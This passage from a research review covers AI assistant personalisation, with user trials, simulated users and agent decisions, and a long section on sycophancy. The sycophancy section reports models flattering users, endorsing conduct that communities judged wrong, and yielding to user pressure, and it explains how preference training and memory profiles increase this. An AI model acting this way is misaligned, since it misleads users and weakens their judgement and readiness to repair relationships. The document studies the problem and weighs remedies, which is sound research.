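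The benchmark has only one question per person, so the personalised models' low scores are weak evidence of how well they would learn from 15 comparisons. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to work from text about the user, and trained them on data from other sources. A reward model's score on the benchmark also may not predict how good an assistant it will produce. When the researchers used six reward models to train a small policy, the least accurate one produced the second-best results.

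### Learned numbers compared with text profiles

The options compare roughly as follows for a model with 8 billion weights. The storage figures are based on two bytes per number and one per character, and exclude past chats and shared weights.

| | Text profile | Component weights | User embedding | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored per user | 5,000 characters | 6 numbers | 32,800 numbers | 4.2 million numbers |
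| Storage for 500 million users | 2.5 terabytes | 6 gigabytes | 33 terabytes | 4.2 petabytes |
| Extra work per answer | Reading the profile | Scoring several replies or steering the writing | Reading a few extra vectors | Loading and applying the adapter |
| Updating | Edit a line | Refit a few weights | Train again | Train again |
| Legibility | Full | Partial, through labels | None | None |

Using learned parameters can take less computation than prompting. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the version that relied on prompting processed 38 times as many tokens as the fine-tuned ones. Cao and colleagues' history network adds about a millisecond to each answer, while the model itself takes more than 100 milliseconds to produce its first token.

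Text is much easier to correct than learned parameters. If Marta's profile wrongly states that she is learning French, she can delete the line. If the same mistake has shaped an embedding or adapter, she cannot find it, and the company would have to identify the chats responsible and train again without them. Deleting her whole embedding or adapter is simple, but shared weights or components trained partly on her choices may still carry traces of them. Cao and colleagues warn that embeddings and stored histories are sensitive data, and want users to be able to inspect and delete them.

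Unlike embeddings and adapters, text also remains usable after a change of model. Component weights can remain usable too, because they belong to a separate reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues built their reward model on a small Qwen model and used it to adapt answers from GPT-4o.

Kirk and colleagues also say that deployed systems typically personalise through the system prompt, which fits the companies' own documentation. But outsiders would find it hard to detect component weights, because a company could use them to choose between finished replies without changing the assistant.

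## Whether personalisation gives people what they prefer

Suppose Marta asks for interview advice and prefers her personalised assistant's three blunt tips to a generic model's answer. She may simply share a common taste. If most people like blunt tips, a pooled model, trained on everybody's ratings, would have given them to her as well. To show that knowing Marta's own preferences helps, researchers have to compare the personalised assistant with a well-trained pooled model. Even if she clearly preferred the personalised assistant, that would not show that its tips help her in the interview.

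Researchers often study personalisation without testing it with users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) checked 31 papers on personalisation from a major 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two included a study with real users of the system.

### A blind trial with 530 people

Kirk and colleagues' *PRISM-X* is the best test so far, because it includes both a generic and a pooled model and its judges were people whose preferences the models had learned. The 530 judges had given ratings for PRISM in 2023 and returned in September 2025. They were born in 52 countries, but nearly half now lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

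Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO on everybody's PRISM ratings. The personalised model also had a user embedding for each participant, learned from that person's own ratings. The prompted model had no extra training but received text about the participant, either basic demographics or a longer profile GPT-4o wrote from their PRISM answers and ratings.

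The trial had four rounds: one on any subject, one on the participant's values, one on a controversy and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, participants typed a message, saw all four models' replies and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and entered the most they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| | Personalised fine-tuning | Pooled fine-tuning | Generic model | Personalised prompting |
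|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Ranked above the generic model | 59% | 58% | – | 43% |
| Rating compared with the generic model | +5.78 | +4.33 | – | −3.61 |
| Weekly price compared with the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning clearly beat the generic model, even on emotional wellbeing, a subject the original PRISM study did not cover. Adding text about the user made people like the model less.

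The benefit of individual data is much less clear. Participants ranked the personalised model above the pooled one 51 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 49 to 53. On ratings, a finer measure, the personalised model led by 1.5 points, but the size of this lead depends on how the researchers handled technical faults, which affected the pooled model most often. The 1.5-point lead comes from their main analysis, which adjusts for the faults statistically. The lead was 0.9 points when they instead excluded every conversation with a fault, and 0.4 when they excluded every participant who had encountered one.

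Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have been partly personalised. If people tend to return to the same subjects, a model that learns what raters like on each subject also learns something about the people who bring it up. The small number of comparisons from each person probably also limited the gain from personalisation, and a method with hundreds per person might gain more.

### What participants rewarded

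Some of the fine-tuned models' success comes from their longer replies. Their first replies averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Participants were 1.57 times as likely to choose a reply for every additional 100 characters. If only length mattered, they would choose a fine-tuned model about 1.25 times as often as the generic one, and the prompted model about 0.82 times as often. They actually chose the personalised model 1.46 times as often as the generic one, the pooled model 1.31 times and the prompted model 0.80 times. By this rough calculation, length could account for a little over half of the personalised model's advantage, most of the pooled model's and about nine tenths of the prompted model's deficit.

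Kirk and colleagues' own adjustment for length gives similar results. The personalised model keeps a significant advantage over the generic model on first choices, rankings and ratings, while the pooled model's advantage shrinks much more. This is the best evidence in the trial that individual data added a benefit. But the adjustment also removes any benefit from useful extra words.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning had made the models more specific, more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, meaning that they acted more like a companion than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to all three traits, even at equal length:

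| | Increase from fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

If these associations are causal, concreteness raised people's ratings the most, but flattery and companionship together raised them almost as much. A higher rating in this trial therefore only partly reflects a better answer.

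Bids for a subscription averaged $2.96 a week. Participants learned only afterwards that no subscription was for sale, so they had some reason to bid honestly. They valued the personalised model 10 cents more than the pooled one, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Participants gave their highest rating and highest bid to the same model 72 per cent of the time. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, during the chat was their stated favourite in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. People may write more to a model because they enjoy it or because it keeps misunderstanding them. Participants wrote slightly more to the personalised model on average, so a company that counted messages would have noticed a benefit, but it would usually have been wrong about which model a given participant liked best.

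### Text about the user in newer models

The poor result for prompting matters most for current products, which personalise mainly through text, but it is also the result least likely to hold for them. Kirk and colleagues used simple prompts with small open models, a setup they do not regard as competitive with the best systems. A larger Llama with 70 billion weights did not help, and its ratings were 6 points lower than the small one's when both had text about the user, but both models date from 2024. The fine-tuned models had also learned from replies of under 50 words, and nobody used any of the models for longer than a short session.

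The age of the preferences was probably less of a problem. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed it still represented their preferences, even though the share who used AI every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a more current test. Its 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to compile a profile of themselves and a list of recent questions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered each question twice, once with nine entries from the profile and once without them. All three models have had extensive preference training, so the answer without profile entries is in effect a strong pooled baseline.

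| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memory only if it meaningfully improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memory where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memory whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction, the average difference in preference between answers with and without memory is small enough to be chance, but results varied widely between models. Participants preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 60 to 31 per cent, whereas they preferred the answers with memory from GPT-5.2 (44 to 35) and Claude (48 to 37). The study's 821 usable judgements were divided among three instructions and three models, so the two smaller leads may also be chance.

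The result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that annotators saw no benefit in 54.6 per cent of personalised answers, and in this study the users themselves judged the answers. But the researchers showed each person only the 15 questions, out of 100, for which memory had changed the answer most, so the percentages apply to cases where personalisation is noticeable, not to everyday use.

People's inconsistency also makes any benefit look smaller. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side 68 per cent of the time. We would expect that rate if one judgement in five went against the person's settled preference. At that error rate, a true lead of 10 percentage points would show up as 6.

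### Which methods people accept

Someone may want a personalised assistant and still object to how the company learns about them. After the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six sources of personalisation for usefulness, control and comfort. The averages, out of 100, were approximately:

| Source | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
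| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic information | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Chat history is the source closest to the memory features in ChatGPT and Claude. Participants rated it almost as useful as written instructions (71 compared with 77), but gave it much lower scores for control (58 compared with 74). This suggests that people object less to what memory does than to their lack of control over it, which an editable list of memories could partly address. However, the survey asked for opinions about short descriptions, and people often leave on features they say they dislike.

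### What simulated users get right and wrong

Kirk and colleagues repeated the trial with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, based on their demographics and what they had written about their values and the AI they wanted. In an easier version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In a harder version, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

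The simulation reproduced average preferences very well. The four models' strengths, as estimated from the simulated rankings, correlated at 0.98 or higher with those estimated from real rankings. The harder version put the models in the right order, and the easier version's only error was to swap the top two.

For individuals, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (C − D) / 6

Four models form six pairs. *C* is the number of pairs that the simulated user and the real user ranked the same way, and *D* is the number they ranked in opposite orders. As a benchmark, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

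| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | Correct favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 69% |

A simulation that is nearly useless for one person can still be nearly right on average, because a weak signal becomes clear over 1,855 rounds of conversation. Much of the error came from the order in which the models were listed. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model listed as the best 45 per cent of the time and the last model listed as the best 7 per cent of the time. Real participants chose the model in each position between 23 and 29 per cent of the time. Since the order was random, this bias favoured no model overall, but it distorted many individual rankings.

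The simulated users also behaved differently from real people in conversation. They brought up universal basic income and remote work, while real people also wanted to discuss abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The simulated users were more polished and flattered the assistant more. In real conversations, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other. With simulated users, the assistant became less flattering after the user flattered it, so a developer relying on simulation could miss how flattery builds up with real users.

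Papers that test only on simulated users can therefore give reasonable evidence that a method beats a generic model, but only weak evidence that it fits individuals. Li and colleagues tested the method behind the personalised model in *PRISM-X* on simulated users, but only a later trial with real people showed how little it added to pooled training. However, GPT-4o with a written persona is now a crude simulator. Models since trained specifically to imitate people may do better, but researchers need to check them against individuals as well as averages.

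### Research assistants for real researchers

Balepur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a tool for work. Their assistant reads papers that a researcher has picked, infers a profile of the researcher, proposes ways to tailor a report (such as adding a section on metrics) and writes it. The researcher can correct the profile and reject proposals along the way.

In tests with simulated researchers, a judge model rated personalised proposals above generic ones in 91 to 95 per cent of comparisons. It also judged that 16 to 28 per cent of the personalised proposals contradicted the question, compared with 7 to 11 per cent of the generic ones. When five real users tried an early version, they liked personalised and generic proposals about equally often, roughly 60 per cent of the time. However, all five preferred the finished personalised report to a generic one.

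In the main study, 21 computer scientists brought their own questions and worked with the assistant for 90 minutes. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it inferred, proposed and wrote. The study had no generic version for comparison, so this figure shows that the tool was useful but not how much personalisation contributed. From the interviews, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common problems that their automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that turned a detail of one paper into a general belief. The most common complaint about proposals was that they were too narrow and would leave out relevant work.

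The researchers then described these problems to four judge models, gave them examples and asked them to predict which outputs a user would dislike. None did better than always predicting that the user would be satisfied. A judge might learn to spot such problems with more training data, but developers would first have to learn about them from users.

### When the assistant decides for the user

A personalised agent can also act on preferences without asking each time. In Groschupp, Lain and colleagues' *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), 307 smartphone users described their attitude to privacy in a few sentences and then decided whether to allow apps' requests for things like location or contacts. GPT-4o decided on the same requests. It agreed with the user 66.5 per cent of the time without the description and 70.4 per cent with it.

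Results again varied widely around this average gain of four percentage points. Agreement rose by as much as 55 points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others. In the cases the researchers inspected, it rose most for people who held strong views and acted on them, for example by granting every request. Some of those for whom it fell had written permissive descriptions of their preferences and then refused most requests, or the reverse, so their stated preferences were a poor guide to their choices.

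Agreement with users' own decisions may also be the wrong goal. Users allowed 45 per cent of the requests that the researchers had classed as clearly unnecessary. Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants 611 decisions on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, along with the model's reasons. Participants sided with the model 49 per cent of the time and against it 42 per cent. They accepted 60 per cent of its decisions when it had been stricter than they were, but only 27 per cent when it had been more lenient. These second judgements are closer to considered preferences than the quick first decisions were, although participants may have found a wrong explanation persuasive.

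An agent can also leave the hard cases to the user. If GPT-4o allowed a request only when it was almost certain, and otherwise refused or asked, it could decide 64 per cent of the requests itself without ever granting access that the user had refused. But in 30 per cent of its decisions, it would refuse something the user had allowed.

An agent that chooses films and books for people may make dull selections. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people each choose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. A generic agent and a personalised one, which had a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, chose from the same lists. The generic agent's picks were 2.2 standard deviations more mainstream than people's own. The personalised agent's picks were 0.7 standard deviations less mainstream than people's own, but its selection for each person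 was slightly less varied on one of two measures.

In a separate test with 1,000 Facebook users, agents repeatedly chose between pairs of pages that the user already followed. The personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the generic agent's choices or random picks from the same pairs. The user liked every option, so the personalised agent was leaving out some of that person's interests.

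Matz and colleagues did not ask whether people would have enjoyed the agents' choices, and a narrower selection may suit someone who wants a thriller. But with most of the personalised agents, participants with unusual or varied taste were no more likely than others to get unusual or varied picks. Agents matched these differences better when they could see what the person had chosen from the same list, but their selections were then also narrower.

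### Use over days and weeks

Longer trials could show whether personalisation helps people do something they want to do. The most encouraging is *MindfulAgents* (2026), which randomly assigned 91 people to a personalised meditation assistant or a static one. After a standard course, participants could practise as often as they liked for two weeks. Those with the personalised assistant averaged 0.94 sessions a day, compared with 0.40 for the others. People who sign up for a meditation study presumably want to meditate, so returning for another session is better evidence of benefit here than it would be for a chatbot. But most participants had meditated before, and the number of sessions doesn't show whether they felt calmer.

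A change that is the same for every user can also increase use. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a field experiment with 9,586 new users of an AI platform. Some got a warmer, more relational persona, identical for all of them, on the same underlying model. They went on to chat more and to request more work from the assistant, whatever they had first come for. A company that compared a warm personalised assistant with a neutral generic one could easily mistake the effect of warmth for an effect of personalisation.

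Very large trials exist in marketing, where companies already count clicks and sales. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) reports on a trial with about 8.8 million inactive users of an app, nine tenths of whom were assigned to messages managed by an AI agent. The trial's main measure was the number of days on which people did something in the app. This suits a company that wants customers back, but it doesn't show whether a customer found something useful or gave in to a well-timed notification.

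Personalised writing suggestions may increase engagement while leaving users worse off. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared suggestions based on the passages a participant had highlighted with suggestions based on the full source texts. Personalisation increased superficial engagement with the reading and reduced people's autonomy and ownership in the writing. The personalised suggestions also drew on less text, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of that difference from the effect of tailoring.

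## Sycophancy: approval without accuracy

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic, and participants rated the more sycophantic models more highly. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts or good judgement warrant. An assistant can be sycophantic without writing anything false, for example by praising the layout of a business plan without mentioning that the business has no likely customers.

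### Where kindness ends and sycophancy begins

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views and accepting their description of a problem without question. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (adopting the user's position) from praise (how highly the model rates the position, the work or its author). A model could tell a novelist that the plot makes no sense and still call the chapter a masterpiece, so a test that measures only agreement would miss the flattery.

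Sycophancy is different from politeness, warmth or agreeing with someone who is right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that support for the user counts as sycophancy only when it compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or takes the place of a correction the user needed. This rule is useful, but applying it takes judgement.

Suppose a man whose father has died of a heart attack asks whether he should have called an ambulance sooner. The assistant can tell him that it makes sense to keep going back over that night, which acknowledges his feelings without making a claim about the facts. It can also truthfully say that warning signs look clearer afterwards, and it need not volunteer survival statistics. But it has no grounds for telling him that nothing could have saved his father. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) sorts replies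 into five levels of validation instead of two categories, which suits a case like this because comfort turns into false reassurance gradually.

Suppose Owen wants to put his savings into a café that needs 400 customers a day, on a street where few people walk. A warm reply can praise his menu, as long as it also makes clear that the street has too few passers-by to support the café. If Owen asked only for a spelling check of his plan, the assistant could reasonably correct the spelling and mention the problem in one sentence. Leaving the problem out to keep him happy would be sycophantic, though he might fairly reply that he hadn't asked about it.

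Suppose Marta asks an assistant whether it is wrong to move her mother into a care home against her mother's wishes. No fact settles this, so a researcher can't check the answer for accuracy. But they can give the assistant the same facts twice, once from someone leaning towards the move and once from someone leaning against it. If it tells both that they are right, its answer depends on the user's leaning. An assistant that gives both the same answer passes this test, but that answer can still be wrong.

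### How preference training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain why training on comparisons can make a model agree more with false claims. Their general rule, covered in the section on reward models, is that a trait becomes more common when it goes with higher reward among the starting model's own replies. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change is

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

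Here *p* is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the false claim. The average of exp(reward/β) is m₁ for those replies, m₀ for replies that correct the user, and Z for all replies.

Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The starting model agrees 40 per cent of the time, and raters choose the agreeing reply over a correction in 55 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores agreement 0.2 points higher, so for simplicity every correction scores 0 and every agreeing reply 0.2. With β at 0.1, m₁ is exp(2), or about 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 3.6. The rate of agreement rises by 0.24 × 6.4 / 3.6, or 43 percentage points, so the optimal policy agrees 83 per cent of the time.

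| Starting model agrees | Raters choose agreement | β | Optimal policy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 0.1 | 83% |
| 40% | 55% | 1 | 45% |
| 40% | 45% | 0.1 | 8% |
| 1% | 55% | 0.1 | 7% |

(Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.) In the third row, raters slightly favour corrections, so the same training nearly eliminates agreement with the false claim, which matters for the debate about remedies. In the last row, the starting model almost always corrects the user, which makes *p*(1 − *p*) small and limits the damage.

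In practice, agreeing replies and corrections each vary in score, and the result of strong training depends mostly on the highest-scoring replies. In a hypothetical example, all agreeing replies score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest score 3. Corrections score lower on average, so gentle training with β at 2 raises agreement from 40 to 45 per cent. Stronger training with β at 0.5 instead reduces agreement to 11 per cent, because the few excellent corrections now outweigh all other replies. The reverse can also happen if a few flattering replies score extremely well.

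Raters might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when users judge replies to their own requests. They have not tested this, but if it is true, thumbs ratings from users are riskier training data than judgements from independent raters. The conjecture would also fit OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Balancing the data politically would not help, because raters can reward agreement with users on both sides of the same question.

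To test for the bias in practice, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and three public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. As the theory predicts, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the rest. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

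This supports the mechanism, but the instructions may also have changed the style of the replies, and the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging tone. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion weights, and they favoured the correction for most of the questions.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward whenever the user's claim is false:

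corrected reward = r − λA

*A* is 1 if the reply agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is λ = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if training would not have raised agreement. In the example about muscle, λ is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, which cancels the advantage that raters gave to agreement. The researchers prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the result of ordinary RLHF among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

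The corrected policy still agrees with the false claim 40 per cent of the time, because the penalty removes only the agreement that training would have added. A developer could set a higher λ, but might lose more of the gains from preference training. The calculation also needs a separate λ for each request. A single shared λ is more practical, but it holds agreement steady only on average.

The developer also has to know which claims are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The program that detects agreement will also make mistakes, for example on a reply that argues from the user's premises without stating a position, and the model may learn to exploit those mistakes during training. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting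 a measure of agreement from the reward.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Sycophancy is easiest to study when users make false claims, but people also ask for advice about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did, though this figure appears to be in percentage points, since it matches the average across the study's three sets of requests.

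| Requests | People's endorsement rate | Models' endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side. The median model endorsed or rejected the action in only 885 of its 3,027 advice replies, so the models did not endorse most of what users told them.

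Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the chatbot was either agreeable or critical. The effects of the agreeable version, in points on scales from 1 to 7, were:

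| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Readiness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

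A company that chose between the two versions on ratings, trust or intended return visits would pick the agreeable one. Warm and neutral replies had much the same effect on people's judgement, so making the agreeable version sound colder would not help. Participants trusted the advice more when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it did not influence them more. They often described the agreeable models as objective or fair, so users may not recognise sycophancy.

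The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so the table does not show how much of each difference comes from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some people who felt less need to apologise may have been right. The study measured intentions straight after one conversation, not whether anyone later repaired a relationship.

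Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect and describes sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on user preference. But Meng disputes the comparison with people, arguing that highly rated comments by strangers may not resemble ordinary social life, in which people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant may seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

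In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an AI to be impartial, and they got similar results with paid crowd workers as the baseline. It remains unclear whether the gap would be smaller if the models were compared with friends. The answer could affect the claim that models flatter more than people do, but not the experiments, which compare two versions of an AI's advice.

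### When the assistant knows the user

All of these effects came from assistants with no stored information about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models that had such information. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

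| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from excusing the user in 30 per cent of replies to roughly 75 per cent. The profile only summarised the student's chats, yet for three of the models it had a much larger effect than the chats themselves. Jain and colleagues suggest that the accompanying instruction to personalise may matter more than the information. Some models also became more agreeable when the context contained nothing about the user, only unrelated conversations written by another program.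 Llama's agreement rose by 15 points in this case.

The students rated how closely the model's explanations of policy mirrored their own political views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model their chats made no significant difference overall, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model had worked out their politics very accurately.

Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial products, so they built their own simple version. All five models are now old, and ten dilemmas is a small sample. The table is good evidence that a memory profile can greatly increase sycophancy, but it does not show how much the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini increases it today.

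Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that the effect of personalisation on epistemic independence depends on the assistant's role. They gave nine models invented user profiles that randomly combined age, education, personality and other traits, and a judge model compared the replies with unpersonalised ones. If profiles made no difference, the judge would rate the personalised reply higher on any given quality in 50 per cent of pairs.

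| Role | More emotional validation | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on personal questions | 66% | Accepted the user's framing more in only 27% of pairs |
| Judge of who was at fault | 64% | No consistent change in framing or blame |
| Partner in a debate | – | More open to the user's position in 70% of pairs |

When giving advice, the typical model was kinder and more likely to question how the user saw the problem. If Owen asked how to make his café succeed, it might question whether someone with his dislike of risk should open one. But a challenge based on a personality profile can be as wrong as agreement, and the judge model did not check whether the challenges were sound.

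In a debate, by contrast, personal information made the models give way. One model also took part in ten-round debates. Having a profile of its opponent did not by itself make it change sides more often, but it changed sides significantly more often when the opponent argued from personal experience. In similar exchanges about long-term goals, such arguments made it more likely to endorse what the user wanted at that moment. For example, someone training for a race could use them to persuade an assistant to approve a third rest day in a row.

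The two studies seem to conflict over Reddit dilemmas. A memory profile made three of Jain and colleagues' models much more lenient, but Kelley and Riedl's profiles hardly affected how models assigned blame. The instructions may explain the difference, since Jain and colleagues told the model to personalise, while Kelley and Riedl gave no guidance on how to use the profile. Kelley and Riedl's profiles were also random, so a model could not learn from them what the person had done or said. If the instructions are the cause, companies could fix much of the problem by rewording theirs.

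### How sycophantic current models are

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers the models behind the main chat products as of September 2026, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A judge model counted the considerations each model gave for and against the option the participant was leaning towards. Every model gave more in favour than against, and on average every model also agreed with participants and flattered them. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Some of the one-sidedness may be justified, because people often lean towards a sensible option.

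Sycophancy can rise and fall across generations of the same model family. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small, and most of it came from certain categories of request and certain models.

Pressure from the user can matter more than the choice of model. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked models questions about dementia care at five levels of pressure and scored the answers against seven ethical and practical criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met an average of 5.2 criteria at the first level and 3.2 at the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 5.4 to 1.6. A family carer who pushes for a particular answer may therefore get much worse advice than one who asks an open question.

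A common measure of the effect of pressure is the flip rate, the share of answers a model changes when the user objects. But a model may also change its answer by chance, or because any second message prompts it to reconsider. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests 11 models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore pairs each objection with a control conversation that differs only in the user's line. Flip rates measured without such a control probably overstate how much models defer to users.

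### Whether better training can fix it

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that preference data is inherently prone to producing sycophancy. A rater who picks the better of two replies has to combine accuracy, tone, length and other qualities into one choice, and how much each matters depends on the situation. Agreement tends to correlate with perceived quality, so the model learns to agree, and the paper argues that more data won't fix this. Quan Cheng would rather train models on what is wrong with a reply, because errors such as false claims or contradictions can be checked one at a time.

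More data of the same kind will not remove a consistent bias, but the argument's conclusion is too strong. In Shapira and colleagues' model, the effect of preference training depends on which way raters lean, and training reduces agreement with false claims when raters favour corrections even slightly. The public reward models in their experiment favoured the correction for most questions. Negative feedback has the same weakness, since a user who believes that muscle turns into fat may report the correction as an error.

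Quan Cheng also cites evidence that Claude is less sycophantic than other models, and credits Anthropic's use of written principles in training. Jain and colleagues' results give this little support, because without context Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more sycophantic than Gemini 2.5 Pro and only slightly less so than GPT-5.1. Quan Cheng concedes that tone, creativity and helpfulness are hard to define through prohibitions, and would leave these to preference training while using explicit checks for accuracy and safety. This more modest version of the proposal is easier to accept, and developers who combine verifiable rewards, rubrics and human judgements already do something similar.

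The best evidence that training can reduce sycophancy in a product comes from OpenAI, which reported a drop of more than two thirds after training GPT-5 to avoid it. But OpenAI chose both the measure and the training method, and GPT-5.1 still excused the user in 41 per cent of Jain and colleagues' dilemmas. Sycophancy can therefore fall sharply on a company's own measure and remain common on another.

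Developers can also change the data, for instance by having people who didn't write a request judge the replies. For personal advice, they could ask raters which reply better considers everyone involved, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. None of the studies here tests these changes on a deployed assistant.

For personalised products, Jain and colleagues suggest using memories more selectively and comparing the personalised reply with one written without context. If only the reply without context includes a warning about Owen's lack of customers, the system can restore the warning. This requires generating a second reply, and it catches only the sycophancy that context adds. In their test, between 30 and 73 per cent of the replies without context were sycophantic.

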